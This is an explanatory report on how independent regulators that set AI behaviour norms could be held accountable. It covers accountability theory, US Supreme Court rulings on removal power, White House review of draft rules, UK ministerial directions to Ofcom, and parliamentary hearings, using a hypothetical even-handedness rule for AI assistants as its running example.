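# How Independent Regulators That Set AI Norms Can Be Held Accountable

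## What it means for an independent regulator to be accountable

An independent regulator is a public body that has legal powers and makes decisions without day-to-day direction from ministers or presidents. Independent regulators cap energy prices, supervise banks, license medicines and block mergers. In *Who watches the watchdogs?* (2024), the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee put the number of UK regulators at around 90.

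A legislature could give an independent regulator the job of setting AI norms, meaning rules or official standards about how AI systems should behave, including what they refuse, what they favour and what they present as fair. This report calls a regulator with that job a norms body. Its members would not be elected, but their rules would shape the answers many people get from AI systems. Someone outside the body must therefore be able to question its work, correct it and, if necessary, shut the body down. It is difficult to arrange this without also giving that outsider the power to write the rules.

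Governments already use several tools to hold independent regulators accountable. Legislatures hold hearings, statutes require regulators to give reasons for their decisions, and courts decide whether regulators have acted lawfully (judicial review). Sunset clauses end a body or a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it, and outside auditors examine what a regulator has achieved. Nearly all experience with these tools comes from fields such as energy, finance and medicines, so conclusions about how they would work for regulators that set AI norms are extrapolations.

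Suppose a norms body issues an "even-handedness rule" requiring an assistant that is asked about a contested political question to set out the main positions fairly and not urge one on the user.

### Explaining, questioning and facing consequences

"Accountability" was originally a bookkeeping term. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, traces it to 1085, when William I of England required property holders to render a count of what they possessed. Now authorities answer to citizens instead. People also use the word loosely as praise, to mean something close to "good government". Bovens wanted a definition narrow enough that one could tell whether a given arrangement qualified.

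Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is the person or institution the actor must answer to, such as a legislature, a court or an audit office. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

To account for the even-handedness rule, the norms body might first tell a legislative committee which questions it treated as contested, and why. Members would then ask why, for example, drug policy counts as contested but vaccine safety does not. They might publish a finding that the body chose its list badly. The chair might then resign, the legislature might amend the statute, or the body might only face a few weeks of bad press.

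Bovens's definition requires that the actor may face consequences, even if the forum never imposes them, because otherwise the actor is only supplying information. Bovens prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because some effective forums cannot punish anyone. Many ombudsmen, the officials who investigate citizens' complaints, lack formal power to impose penalties but still secure redress. Audit offices expose waste and leave it to parliament to put pressure on the minister.

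Publishing documents and holding consultations both fall short of this definition. A norms body could put every draft and every set of minutes online and still answer to nobody, because no particular forum has to read them or respond. People who comment on a draft rule during a consultation contribute to it but do not sit in judgement on it. Both practices can, however, supply a forum with evidence.

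Most regulators face what Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. Legislators, judges, auditors, professional peers and interest groups ask for different information and apply different standards, so conduct that satisfies one forum may not satisfy another.

### Accountability and control

Control is the power to make or dictate a body's decisions, rather than to judge them afterwards. Bovens uses the word more broadly and treats accountability as one form of control, but also distinguishes accountability from orders, directives and financial incentives, which steer conduct without requiring anyone to explain or justify it.

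Confusing accountability with control creates a false dilemma. Busuioc's *Accountability, Control and Independence* (2009) finds this confusion throughout the literature on European Union agencies, where writers asked for bodies that were both independent and under control, then despaired of getting them. Busuioc resolves the dilemma by sorting checks by when they occur. Before a body starts work, the legislature sets its powers, its tasks and the limits of its discretion in a mandate. Annual reports, hearings and audits come after a decision. Between those points there may be ongoing control, in which a politician or department steers a decision while the body is still making it. A body can stay independent under a mandate and later scrutiny, but ongoing control takes back what the legislature delegated to it.

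Ongoing control need not be written into any statute. Busuioc interviewed directors and board members of several EU agencies. The European Commission generally has only one vote on these agencies' boards, but one board member described how it prevailed anyway. The board could decide as it liked, but the Commission could then ask how the agency would pay for the decision. The interviews were provisional, and they show that such steering happens in some agencies but not how common it is. A minister could gain a say over the even-handedness rule in the same way.

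Timing is an imperfect guide, though. Bovens points to a Danish parliamentary committee that makes ministers explain their positions before they negotiate in Brussels, so they give an account in advance. Bovens also counts a forum's power to block or amend a decision among the possible consequences, which makes accountability harder to distinguish from control. A legislature that rejects each draft of the even-handedness rule until it likes the wording acts after each decision, but it is still dictating the rule. The distinction depends on whether the forum judges the body's reasons or substitutes its own decision for the body's.

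### The parts of independence

A regulator's legal independence usually depends on four things: who appoints its leaders and for how long, on what grounds they can be removed, who supplies its budget, and whether a minister may issue it instructions or overturn its decisions. *The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010) breaks these down into a longer checklist, including whether leaders can serve a second term and whether they may hold other public office.

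Few regulators have all four parts in full. The *RSCAS Regulatory Agencies Report* (2009), a worldwide survey, found that leaders typically serve renewable five-year terms and that only a court can reverse the regulator's policy decisions. But politicians can give the typical regulator policy instructions, open an inquiry into it and control its budget. Funding is a common weak point. According to Commbox's summary of *Being an Independent Regulator*, 88% of surveyed regulators have annual budgets, which exposes them to pressure every year.

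Protection from removal has mattered most in the United States. In 1935, the Supreme Court held in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* that a president could not dismiss certain commissioners over policy disagreements. The Court returned to the question in 2026.

In 2010 the European Court of Justice ruled against Germany because its states had placed their data protection authorities under state oversight. The German government had argued that this oversight only checked whether the authorities acted legally. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) (2010), the court took "complete independence" to mean freedom from direct or indirect outside influence, and it wanted the authorities outside government because the government might itself be an interested party. Yet the court saw no conflict between this independence and a duty to report periodically to parliament. SCL's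 *The Independence Illusion* criticizes the ruling and defends the German oversight as a necessary element in a democratic society. It cites the court's own Advocate General, who had seen nothing to indicate that the oversight hindered the authorities.

Some statistical evidence supports the court's view that reporting and independence can go together. In *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies*, Hanretty and Koop used the legal provisions of 175 regulators to estimate how independent each one was on paper. Regulators with heavier reporting duties to the legislature tended to have more formal independence. This correlation comes from regulators' own survey answers, and it cannot show what happens when a legislature adds a reporting duty to an existing regulator.

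Hanretty and Koop also found that who appoints a regulator's leaders had no useful relation to the rest of its formal independence. It may still matter in practice. In Britain, where ministers appoint the boards of the main economic regulators, the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee reported a "worrying perception" that political loyalty counted for more than suitability in some appointments. Gilardi and Maggetti compared formal independence with independence in practice for 16 European regulators and found only a weak, statistically insignificant relationship. Sweden's financial regulator had high formal independence but little in practice, while Germany's seemed more independent in practice than in law.

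### Why legislatures give the power away

The oldest explanation for why legislatures delegate to independent regulators is that politicians lack the expertise to write detailed rules and keep them up to date. Majone (1998), in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, finds this incomplete, since legislators write very detailed tax law and can hire experts. He argues that the main reason is credibility. One majority cannot bind the next, so people have little reason to trust a promise that has to outlast an election. For example, a privately owned utility cannot move its pipes once it has built them, and politicians may then be tempted to force its prices below cost. A company that foresees this invests too little. Between 1907 and 1922, nearly thirty American states created utility commissions, and some economic historians think the purpose was to stop cities from imposing rules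 that would scare off investment.

Distance from elections also protects against lobbying, a benefit that a former official at two British regulators put to the House of Lords committee.

These reasons apply unevenly to AI norms. Consistency has some value, because a developer that has built its training around one version of the even-handedness rule would not want the rule to change with each government. Expertise helps with testing assistants but much less with deciding which political positions deserve a hearing. Distance from elections seems to be the strongest reason, because people ask assistants about the government of the day, which makes the government an interested party in the European court's sense.

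### The democratic objection and Majone's reply

John Locke held that a legislature cannot delegate lawmaking, because its own power is delegated to it by the people. Marver Bernstein, an American critic of independent commissions, complained in 1955 that they substituted "the voice of the expert for the voice of the people". A witness told the House of Lords committee that people "can't vote out bad regulators". Majone partly agrees. In his view, elected politicians can transfer their powers to a regulator but not their legitimacy, and the loss of legitimacy is a possible drawback of every delegation.

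Majone replies that legitimacy can come from elsewhere. Elected legislators create the regulator by statute, limit its task and choose its procedures. The regulator then has to give reasons, hear from the public and defend itself in court. Majone puts the duty to give reasons first because it gives critics, reviewers and judges something to examine. Politicians may even keep a power to overrule the regulator, provided that they use it publicly and that using it is neither too easy nor too hard. Under the German merger law that Majone describes, the economics minister could approve a merger that the cartel office had refused, but only after obtaining the opinion of a separate expert commission. Ministers rarely used this power. The European Central Bank was at the other extreme. Its only formal accountability requirement was an annual report, and with minor exceptions the member states could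 change its status only by unanimous treaty amendment. Majone thought the bank could have been designed better.

Majone acknowledges that this reply works best for a regulator with a narrow goal, because outsiders can then check results against the goal. When a decision affects other areas and brings values into conflict, Majone reserves the choice for elected politicians. Charles Randell, a former chair of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, similarly told the House of Lords committee that regulators lack the democratic legitimacy to settle questions such as which consumers may end up excluded from services.

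Setting AI norms would involve value judgements, even if the regulator called its work technical. *Inductive risk and the legitimacy of non-majoritarian institutions* applies an argument from the philosophy of science to unelected expert bodies. Anyone who decides that the evidence is good enough to act on must weigh how bad each kind of mistake would be, and that weighing is a value judgement. The paper concludes that a naive claim to be value-free is a poor general basis for such a body's legitimacy. For AI norms, then, Majone's reply holds only if the legislature makes the largest value choices in the statute and the regulator can show how it made the rest.

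### What makes AI norms hard to check

The even-handedness rule has five features that would trouble any forum. They are inferences from the example, not findings about a working regulator.

Setting a norm for how AI handles contested questions involves many value judgements. The regulator has to decide which questions are contested, which positions count as main ones and what a fair summary looks like. The causes of climate change and the right level of a carbon tax are different sorts of question, but many people would dispute where the line between them falls. A forum that disagrees with the regulator's answer may have found a mistake, or it may just have different politics.

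The rule also affects an assistant's answers only indirectly, because developers do not write them one by one. They train a model on examples and feedback, which shape its behaviour only roughly. If an assistant gives a slanted account of immigration policy, the fault may lie in the rule, in the company's reading of it or in the training. Bovens's "problem of many hands" is the difficulty of finding out who in a large organisation contributed what to an outcome. Here the problem extends across the regulator, the company and the model.

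A change to a widely used assistant affects all its users at about the same time. A slight bias may be impossible to notice in any single conversation but matter a good deal across millions, so individual complaints are a poor way to detect the harm.

Only a few companies make the most widely used assistants, so a general rule for them is close to a separate decision about each one. Each company has the motive and the money to try to influence the rule, and the norms body would depend on them for much of its information. Gilardi and Maggetti measure independence from the regulated industry separately from independence from politicians, and a forum overseeing a norms body would have to look for influence from both.

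Some of the evidence has to stay secret. If the regulator published the exact questions it uses to test for even-handedness, companies could train their assistants to be even-handed on those questions and no others. Users' conversations are private, and training methods are trade secrets. A forum may therefore have to judge the rule after seeing some of the evidence only in private, or without seeing it at all.

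Any tool for holding a norms body accountable should be judged by whether it reveals or corrects bad decisions and whether it lets the forum override good ones. Suppose the body draws up its list of "main positions" so that the governing party's view always appears and its rivals' views often do not. A useful tool would expose this and get the list changed. But if the list is sound and a committee chair wants one embarrassing position removed, the tool should not let the chair force the change.

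## Removal, directions and draft review: how the executive can control a regulator

A president or minister who dislikes what a regulator is doing has three main ways to change it. They can dismiss members to change who makes the decisions. They can use directions and priorities to tell the remaining members what to write, or where to spend their time and money. They can also have officials review draft rules and alter the text before the public sees it. Together, these powers can change most of what the regulator does under its statute without changing the statute itself.

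### Dismissal and the end of *Humphrey's Executor*

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair competition and deceptive business practices. Congress gave it five commissioners with seven-year terms, allowed no more than three from one party, and let the president remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump fired the two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not allege any of the three grounds for removal.

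Slaughter sued, and a district court ruled for her because *Humphrey's Executor* had upheld the same statute in 1935. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court reversed that judgment six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026).

Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, began with the Constitution, which vests "the executive Power" in a single president. He reasoned that officials who help the president use the president's power, so they must answer to the president, and that they would do so only if the president could fire them. He quoted Alexander Hamilton's warning that dividing executive power among several people "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". He also relied on a 1789 debate in the first Congress, when the House replaced a clause that would have made the first department head "removable by the President" with one that assumed the president already had that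 power.

The Court had avoided this conclusion in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) by calling the FTC's work "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial". Roberts answered that the FTC writes rules with the force of law, decides cases in house and sues companies in federal court, all of which is executive work. The majority kept the 1935 observation that an agency with no executive power may fall outside the president's power of removal, and overruled whatever else remained of the decision.

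How much room this leaves is uncertain. The majority accepted that Congress may create independent agencies to assist with its own functions, and it cited an older case that distinguished investigating and informing from bringing lawsuits. It also declined to rule on judges of specialized bodies such as the Tax Court. The law firm DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) predicts that lower courts will settle the boundary agency by agency. A norms body that issued a binding even-handedness rule and fined developers for breaking it would closely resemble the FTC. If it only tested assistants and reported its results to Congress, it would have a better claim to protection, but it could not make developers follow the rule.

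Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson. In her reading, the House decided in 1789 only that the president could remove officers without an express grant from Congress, not whether Congress could limit that power. She agreed that officials should be responsive to the president but thought the Constitution also values continuity and impartiality, and that elected politicians should strike the balance. Presidents already had plenty of influence over the FTC, since they chose its chair, could shape its budget and could still remove a commissioner who neglected the job. Its priorities had shifted from one administration to the next.

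Sotomayor also argued that the other safeguards depend on protection from removal. A rule that no party may hold more than three seats does little if the president can fire everyone from the other party. By the time of the ruling, the FTC had only two commissioners left. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Trump has also fired Democratic members of agencies that protect people from workplace discrimination and unsafe products. DLA Piper warns that dismissals can stop an agency from acting, because it may no longer have enough members for a valid vote.

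Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the majority but wrote separately about the power the president had gained. Congress had given independent agencies broad powers to make rules and judge disputes, possibly because it believed that presidents would not control them. Presidents now control those powers at all of these agencies at once. A company that fends off an investigation by one agency could face a hostile new rule from another. Congress would struggle to take the powers back, because a president could veto the bill. One of Gorsuch's examples is closely related to the even-handedness rule. In 2025 the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission objected to a television host's remarks and suggested that the agency would have more work to do unless broadcasters took action.

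### The exception for the Federal Reserve

On the same day, the Court decided *Trump v. Cook* (2026), which concerned the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. In August 2025 Trump had tried to fire Lisa Cook, one of the bank's governors, over alleged false statements on mortgage documents. No earlier president had tried to fire a governor in the bank's 111-year history. The Court voted five to four to leave in place an order that kept Cook in office while the litigation continued.

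Roberts also wrote this opinion. Governors serve 14-year terms, and the statute lets the president remove them only "for cause". The Court held that this protection is constitutional because the founding generation had kept the First and Second Banks of the United States free from presidential control, on the principle that politicians should not interfere in monetary policy. Roberts required a substantial threshold for "cause", rejecting the government's argument that the bar is very low. Whether the threshold is met depends partly on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. The reason for removal must show unfitness for the office, and a wish for a "more congenial" replacement is not enough.

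The Court ruled against Trump because he had skipped the procedure, and did not decide whether the mortgage allegation met this threshold. Before dismissing Cook, he had to explain the evidence to her, give her some way to respond and set a deadline for responding. The ruling is interim, and Trump could try again after giving her that chance.

In her *Slaughter* dissent, Sotomayor welcomed the exception but asked why the principle behind it should apply only to monetary policy. If it is limited in that way, it will not help a norms body, which has no eighteenth-century predecessor. The *Cook* procedure is still a useful model for countries whose constitutions allow it. Under it, a president who wanted to remove a member over the even-handedness rule would have to state a charge, hear the member's answer and possibly defend the charge in court.

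### White House review of draft rules

Trump brought the independent agencies' daily work under closer control sixteen months before *Slaughter*. Executive Order 14215, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (2025), requires them to send every significant draft and final rule for review before publication to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that had long reviewed the rules of ordinary departments. The order exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy but not its supervision of banks.

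The order justifies this on the same grounds as Roberts, that agencies with wide powers were issuing important rules without review by the one executive official whom the whole country elects. It adds that central supervision makes the execution of federal law more coherent, which is a fair point where two agencies regulate the same companies.

Besides requiring review of drafts, the order directs the White House budget director to set performance standards for the heads of independent agencies and report to the president on how well they meet them. The director can also adjust an agency's spending to suit the president's priorities and, if the law permits, forbid spending on a particular activity. Agency chairs must regularly coordinate their policies with White House staff. The opinions of the president and the attorney general on questions of law bind every employee.

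Suppose a US norms body lists the president's tariffs as a contested question, so an assistant asked about them must give the case for and against. The president thinks the tariffs are an obvious success and wants them off the list. Under the order, OIRA would receive the draft rule first and could press for the change, so the public might comment on a version that no longer mentioned tariffs. The attorney general could decide what "contested political question" means in the statute, and the body's lawyers could not argue for another reading. The budget director might cut off money for testing how assistants answer questions about trade.

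None of these steps requires a dismissal, though the power to dismiss makes each of them harder to resist. The order also does not require the White House to publish what it asked for. The 1993 order that established the basis for the review system did require agencies to identify, after publication, any changes that OIRA had suggested. That gives outsiders some record of edits to a text, but no record of a rule that the regulator decided not to draft.

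### Ministerial directions in Britain

British ministers have a more visible power over Ofcom, the communications regulator. Part 3 of the Online Safety Act, *Providers of regulated user-to-user services and regulated search services*, requires Ofcom to write codes of practice for online platforms and search engines. A company that follows a code is treated as having met the corresponding legal duty, so the wording matters. Ofcom sends each draft to the Secretary of State, who normally lays it before Parliament, and either House can reject it within 40 days.

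The Secretary of State can instead direct Ofcom to change the draft. For most codes, the minister can do this only for "exceptional reasons" relating to national security, public safety, public health or relations with a foreign government, or to comply with an international obligation. The direction cannot require a code to include a particular measure. The minister normally has to give reasons and publish the direction, and Ofcom must publish an account of how it revised the draft. Most codes changed in this way then need the approval of both Houses. However, the minister can keep issuing directions on the same grounds until satisfied.

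These limits came out of a long argument. Carnegie UK Trust's *The role of the state* records that the first draft of the bill let a minister change a code to reflect government policy. The next version allowed changes "for reasons of public policy", and the Trust could not see what practical difference this made. In a statement reproduced by Carnegie UK (2023), the government acknowledged concerns about "too great a degree of executive control" and promised to confine the power to exceptional circumstances. It tabled the amendments about a year later. In *Secretary of State powers in the Online Safety Bill*, Carnegie UK welcomed their general direction but would have preferred to remove the power altogether.

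The final British version is fairly close to the kind of public, limited override that Majone accepted. A minister who disliked how the even-handedness rule treated a domestic issue such as school funding would struggle to find a permitted reason for a direction. A direction about tariffs would be easier to justify, because tariffs affect relations with other governments. On that ground, a minister may also withhold both the direction and the reasons for it, but must still tell Parliament that a direction exists, which kind of code it concerns and why it is secret. A separate power in the *Online Safety Act 2023* lets ministers direct Ofcom in response to a threat and requires them to publish their reasons only in some cases.

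### The European court's stricter test

A power like the British one would probably have failed the test that the European Court of Justice applied to data protection authorities in *Commission v Germany* (C-518/07) in 2010. The German government defended state oversight by arguing that democracy requires officials to follow the instructions of a government that answers to parliament. Roberts later accepted a very similar argument. The court replied that democracies can have public bodies outside the ordinary chain of command if the law binds them and courts can review what they do. Legislators could still define the authorities' powers, and parliament or the government could still appoint their leaders.

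The court treated the mere risk of political influence as enough, without proof that any German state had abused its oversight. Part of its reasoning was that an authority that knows its overseer's views may comply in advance. The ruling therefore protects regulators more than the British statute does, because the statute deals only with directions that a minister actually issues. But the ruling also prevents oversight that might have corrected real mistakes. The court was interpreting a European law that required "complete independence", so the ruling does not settle how much independence a norms body should have.

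### Whether removal is itself accountability

The case for letting presidents remove regulators is stronger than defenders of independent agencies sometimes admit. A president meets Bovens's definition of a forum, and voters can in turn judge the president. Roberts argued that when officials use power badly, the people should know "whom to blame—and whom to fire".

Removal could also correct partisan bias that other arrangements would leave in place. Suppose the members of the norms body drew up their list of main positions to favour the party that appointed them, and that party then lost an election. The new president could replace them at once. Under the FTC's old statute they might have stayed for years, because it is hard to prove that biased judgement amounts to neglect or malfeasance.

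Independence from the president does not free a regulator from political pressure. Roberts quoted a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, then a law professor and now one of the dissenters, who wrote that insulating agencies from the president tends to increase Congress's authority over them. If she is right, a norms body protected from the president would still get calls about tariffs from the chairs of congressional committees.

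The opposing argument is that removal at will replaces public reasons with private pressure. A president who can fire members for any reason doesn't have to ask them for an explanation or give one. The letter firing Slaughter mentioned the administration's priorities but didn't identify any decision she had got wrong. The threat of removal can also influence members who are never fired. Roberts himself wrote in *Trump v. Cook* that if any misstep could serve as a pretext for firing a governor, the governor would know it, and it would weigh on decisions about "what to say and how to vote". He limited protection from removal at will to the Federal Reserve for historical reasons, but members of a norms body would feel the same pressure.

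The tariff example favours this second argument. The president need only phone the chair, and if the chair gives way, tariffs disappear from the list with no dismissal and no published reason. Voters cannot blame the president for something they never hear about. Even if the president fires the chair openly, one entry in one rule is unlikely to change many votes, because an election decides hundreds of matters at once. A president in a second term will also not face the voters again.

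Voters may also ask the assistants whether the tariffs are working, so a president who changes the rule changes some of the information voters use to judge the president. Elections are a weaker check on this rule than they would be on, for example, a rule about how assistants answer questions about medicines.

On balance, removal by an elected president can hold a regulator to account for its general performance. It is a poor way to settle how a rule treats one political issue, because there it mostly gives the president control over the regulator rather than holding it to account. A duty to publish reasons, as in the British law, or to hear the member's answer before removal, as in *Cook*, would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

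### What remains possible for a US commission

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who ran OIRA under President Obama, still thinks the United States needs a new AI agency. *The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein, 2026) proposes a body of perhaps five members with a chair, because a group deliberates more and brings in more perspectives than a single head. The commission would investigate, require reports from AI companies, write rules and impose civil penalties, and courts could review the rules and penalties. Sunstein sees a good argument for making the commission independent, to reduce political pressure, but thinks it unlikely, though not impossible, that Congress has the constitutional authority to do so.

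As a substitute, Sunstein suggests that the president could publicly agree to remove members only for cause. Nobody could enforce the promise, but he thinks it could still be important. Its main value would be publicity, since a president who broke it would have to do so openly and would face questions about why. It would offer less protection against private pressure, such as a telephone call, and it would not bind the next president. The powers Sunstein wants for the commission, to make rules and impose penalties, make independence hardest to obtain because the *Slaughter* majority treated them as executive. Current proposals in Congress would instead place a regulator inside the Commerce Department.

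Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, is more pessimistic. In September 2026 Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Gadinis (2026) reads the post as a warning in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a new cabinet agency, Senator John Thune an office that could block the release of a model, and the Treasury an industry body reporting to one of its officials. In Gadinis's view, the president could fire the official at the top under each plan. He slightly overstates the president's control when he writes that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve now answers to the White House. The Court left some cases open, but a regulator with real enforcement powers would be unlikely to fall within them.

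Gadinis proposes that a private board write AI standards and independent auditors check that companies follow them, as in international accounting. The accounting profession's own bodies set up a standards committee in London in 1973 and ran it among themselves for a quarter of a century. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) then refused to recognize the committee's rules unless it changed. In 2001 it became a board separate from the industry that funded it, with full-time members who gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. Since 2009 a group of public regulators has been able to veto board members but has had no say over the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

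This would keep the president from editing the even-handedness rule directly. It would also move the choice of which political positions deserve a hearing even further from voters, to people no legislature chose. Auditors can check whether a company followed a written procedure, but they cannot decide whether tariffs belong on the list. The president would also keep some influence over the board. The accounting board changed because the SEC could withhold recognition, and after *Slaughter* the president can fire the SEC's commissioners. A president who disliked the rule could press them to stop recognizing the board's standards, although that would at least be a public act.

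## Hearings and reports to the legislature

Legislative committees do most of their questioning in public, so voters can see what a committee asked for and what the chair of the norms body replied. A president who wants the even-handedness rule changed, by contrast, can phone the chair and leave no record. Committees also generally lack the power to edit a regulator's rules or dismiss its members, so hearings provide accountability with relatively little control. But researchers who counted hearings in Britain found that many regulators hardly ever have one.

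### One hearing, step by step

A British norms body would probably have a legal duty to write an annual report, as UK regulators usually do, and a minister would lay it before Parliament. A select committee, a cross-party group of legislators that follows a department or subject, could then question the body about the report, but nobody could make the committee hold a hearing.

If the committee goes ahead, its staff, who also support the rest of its work, brief the members and suggest questions. A typical House of Commons committee has five or six permanent staff and a House of Lords committee has three, according to *Parliament and regulators* (Gill, Bishop and Parris, 2024), a study for the Institute for Government think tank.

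The committee's strongest powers are to require the norms body to produce documents and to summon its chair or chief executive to answer questions in person. The body may ask to supply sensitive documents in confidence.

Afterwards the committee may publish a report, which might recommend, for example, that the government amend the statute's definition of a contested political question. The government must reply to recommendations addressed to it but can reject all of them. Recommendations addressed to the norms body would not be binding either.

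Committees do not have to follow up on their earlier work, and they often neglect to. One clerk told Gill and colleagues that a new committee chair "doesn't often care to look back". An exception is the Commons housing committee, which held a session with the social housing regulator to follow up its earlier report on the quality of social housing.

### What a dissatisfied committee can do

Committees hold regulators to account mainly through publicity. The chair of one regulator told Gill and colleagues that committees can do little to punish regulators "beyond a bit of public embarrassment". But embarrassment can be effective. When energy companies were forcing more customers onto prepayment meters, pressure from Parliament prompted Ofgem, the energy regulator, to act. The prospect of a hearing also has some effect, because staff look for their organisation's failures beforehand so that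 the chief executive will not be surprised by them.

British committees have little control over regulators' funding. Departments or the Treasury usually set the budgets, within totals that Parliament approves, and many regulators get some or all of their income from fees. The US Congress has more leverage because it decides agencies' funding in detail and the Senate must confirm the president's nominees to lead them.

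The nearest British equivalent to Senate confirmation is the pre-appointment hearing, in which a committee questions the government's preferred candidate. In most cases ministers can ignore the committee's verdict, and they usually go ahead with the appointment even when it is negative. A few posts, such as the chair of the UK Statistics Authority, require Parliament's approval. The House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee wanted ministers to explain publicly why they appoint anyone a committee has not endorsed.

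Even a non-binding appointment hearing can strengthen a regulator's independence, because candidates have to say in public how they would do the job and what pressure they would resist. At least one chair later found it useful to cite such a commitment when ministers applied pressure. A candidate to chair the norms body could promise at the hearing to publish any request from a minister to change the list of contested questions.

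The legislature as a whole has the strongest sanctions, since it can rewrite the regulator's statute or decline to renew an expiring power. It seldom uses them to punish failure. In a debate recorded in Hansard's *Watchdogs (Industry and Regulators Committee Report)* (2024), Baroness Finn called the Financial Services Authority the central culprit in Britain's failure to supervise its banks before the 2008 crisis, and complained that it was "simply rebranded".

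A change in the law can also be a way to overturn a single decision. The UK's Trade Remedies Authority recommends tariffs, and the government had deliberately limited its own power to modify those recommendations. When the government disliked a recommendation on steel, a minister used emergency secondary legislation to change the authority's powers so that the government could overrule it. Gill and colleagues think this left the authority largely advisory. If a legislature did the same to the norms body because it disliked one entry on the body's list, it would be taking control of the rule, even if it voted in public.

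### Police patrols and fire alarms

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two ways a legislature can oversee an agency. In a "police patrol", legislators inspect a sample of the agency's work for problems on their own initiative. With "fire alarms", they set up procedures that help citizens and interest groups examine the agency's decisions and complain, and they step in when someone does.

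McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators have good reasons to prefer fire alarms, which rely on complaints, to patrols. Legislators on patrol spend much of their time on decisions that bother nobody, and voters give them little credit for it. They can also miss serious violations because they look only at a sample. When legislators wait for complaints, other people do the searching at their own expense, and the legislator who responds gets the thanks. So a Congress that rarely patrols may still be supervising its agencies.

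A former British committee chair made much the same case to Gill and colleagues, saying that it "works pretty well" when a whistleblower or reporter exposes a problem and a committee then investigates. But this depends on someone noticing the problem and being able to raise it. Legislators told the researchers that corporate lobbying gives them a good picture of how regulation affects an industry, but that they hear much less about how it affects consumers. Warnings can also come too late. Problems with new energy suppliers came to light in 2018, but Ofgem was slow to tighten its financial requirements, and 29 energy companies later collapsed, at an estimated cost to customers of £2.7 billion.

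Fire-alarm oversight, which relies on complaints, would probably work worse for AI norms than for energy. Customers know when their energy supplier goes out of business, but few users would notice a slight slant in one AI answer. The people most likely to complain would be party activists collecting answers they dislike and developers who find the rule expensive. Activists on both sides would complain however fair the rule was, so the number of complaints would be a poor measure of bias. A committee therefore needs to request systematic test results before there is a scandal.

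### How often Parliament questions regulators

The best evidence on how much patrolling the British Parliament does comes from Gill and colleagues. No comprehensive public list of regulators existed, so they compiled their own, identifying 116 bodies with statutory powers to set standards, monitor compliance or enforce rules. They then went through the transcripts of the relevant select committees from December 2019 to March 2024, noted each appearance by a regulator and classified the sessions by purpose.

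Only 35 of the 116 regulators had attended a general hearing, a routine session about all of the organisation's work. Another 46 had appeared only for other reasons, most often to help an inquiry into a particular problem. The remaining 35, just under a third, had not appeared at all.

The sessions were also spread very unevenly, with a quarter of the regulators accounting for over 70% of them. The Financial Conduct Authority gave evidence 36 times and Ofgem 24 times, while the Food Standards Agency appeared three times and the nuclear safety regulator twice. The Commons health committee oversaw more regulators than any other committee but had not held a general hearing with any of them since 2019.

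These counts leave out letters and private briefings, so they understate Parliament's contact with regulators. Many of the 35 regulators that had not appeared were small, and some answered to a larger supervisory body instead. But one supervisory body, the Professional Standards Authority, which reviews ten regulators of health professions, had not appeared before any select committee either.

Committees neglect regulators largely because they lack time. They typically meet once or twice a week while Parliament is sitting, and their members have other duties. Formal instructions also matter a little. In 2002 the Commons adopted a list of core tasks for committees that included monitoring regulators, but a 2012 revision dropped the direct reference to them. One clerk cited the current list to explain why the committee did not see monitoring regulators as a core function.

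### What legislators ask

Counting hearings shows who attended but little about what they were asked. Several researchers have used computers to analyse transcripts, mostly those of central banks, which appear often and have clear goals. In *Central banks in parliaments* (2020), Nicolò Fraccaroli, Alessandro Giovannini and Jean-François Jamet measured the topics and tone of hearings with the Bank of England, the European Central Bank and the US Federal Reserve from 1999 to 2019. The banks' legal objectives were the main influence on the topics. Hearings focused less on price stability when unemployment was higher, and their tone was more negative when inflation was further from the bank's aim and when uncertainty was greater.

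This suggests that legislators broadly ask central banks about the job the law gives them and are harsher when results are worse. The method cannot show whether the questions were good or whether a bank changed its conduct because of them, and it would be harder to apply to a norms body. An inflation target gives researchers an independent measure of performance to compare with the questions, but there is no agreed measure of fairness to political positions. Text analysis could still show how much of a hearing was spent on testing methods and how much on the treatment of the questioner's own party.

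Regulators described hearings less favourably to Gill and colleagues. They said that members moved between questions without following up and often misunderstood what the regulator was responsible for. One regulator said, "We never get asked anything about strategy." Members asked the chair of a safety regulator mainly about competition and innovation. Regulators respond defensively, and one official described sending someone to be "as boring and bland as possible". Regulators have an interest in blaming the members who question them, but some parliamentary staff made similar criticisms.

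### The proposed Office for Regulatory Performance

Two months before the Institute for Government published its study, the House of Lords committee also concluded that Parliament's scrutiny of regulators was too reactive. It proposed an Office for Regulatory Performance, an independent statutory body that would review regulators and advise parliamentary committees. The London School of Economics credits the idea to Professor Julia Black. Lord Hollick, who chaired the inquiry, wanted the office to publish an annual report card on every regulator.

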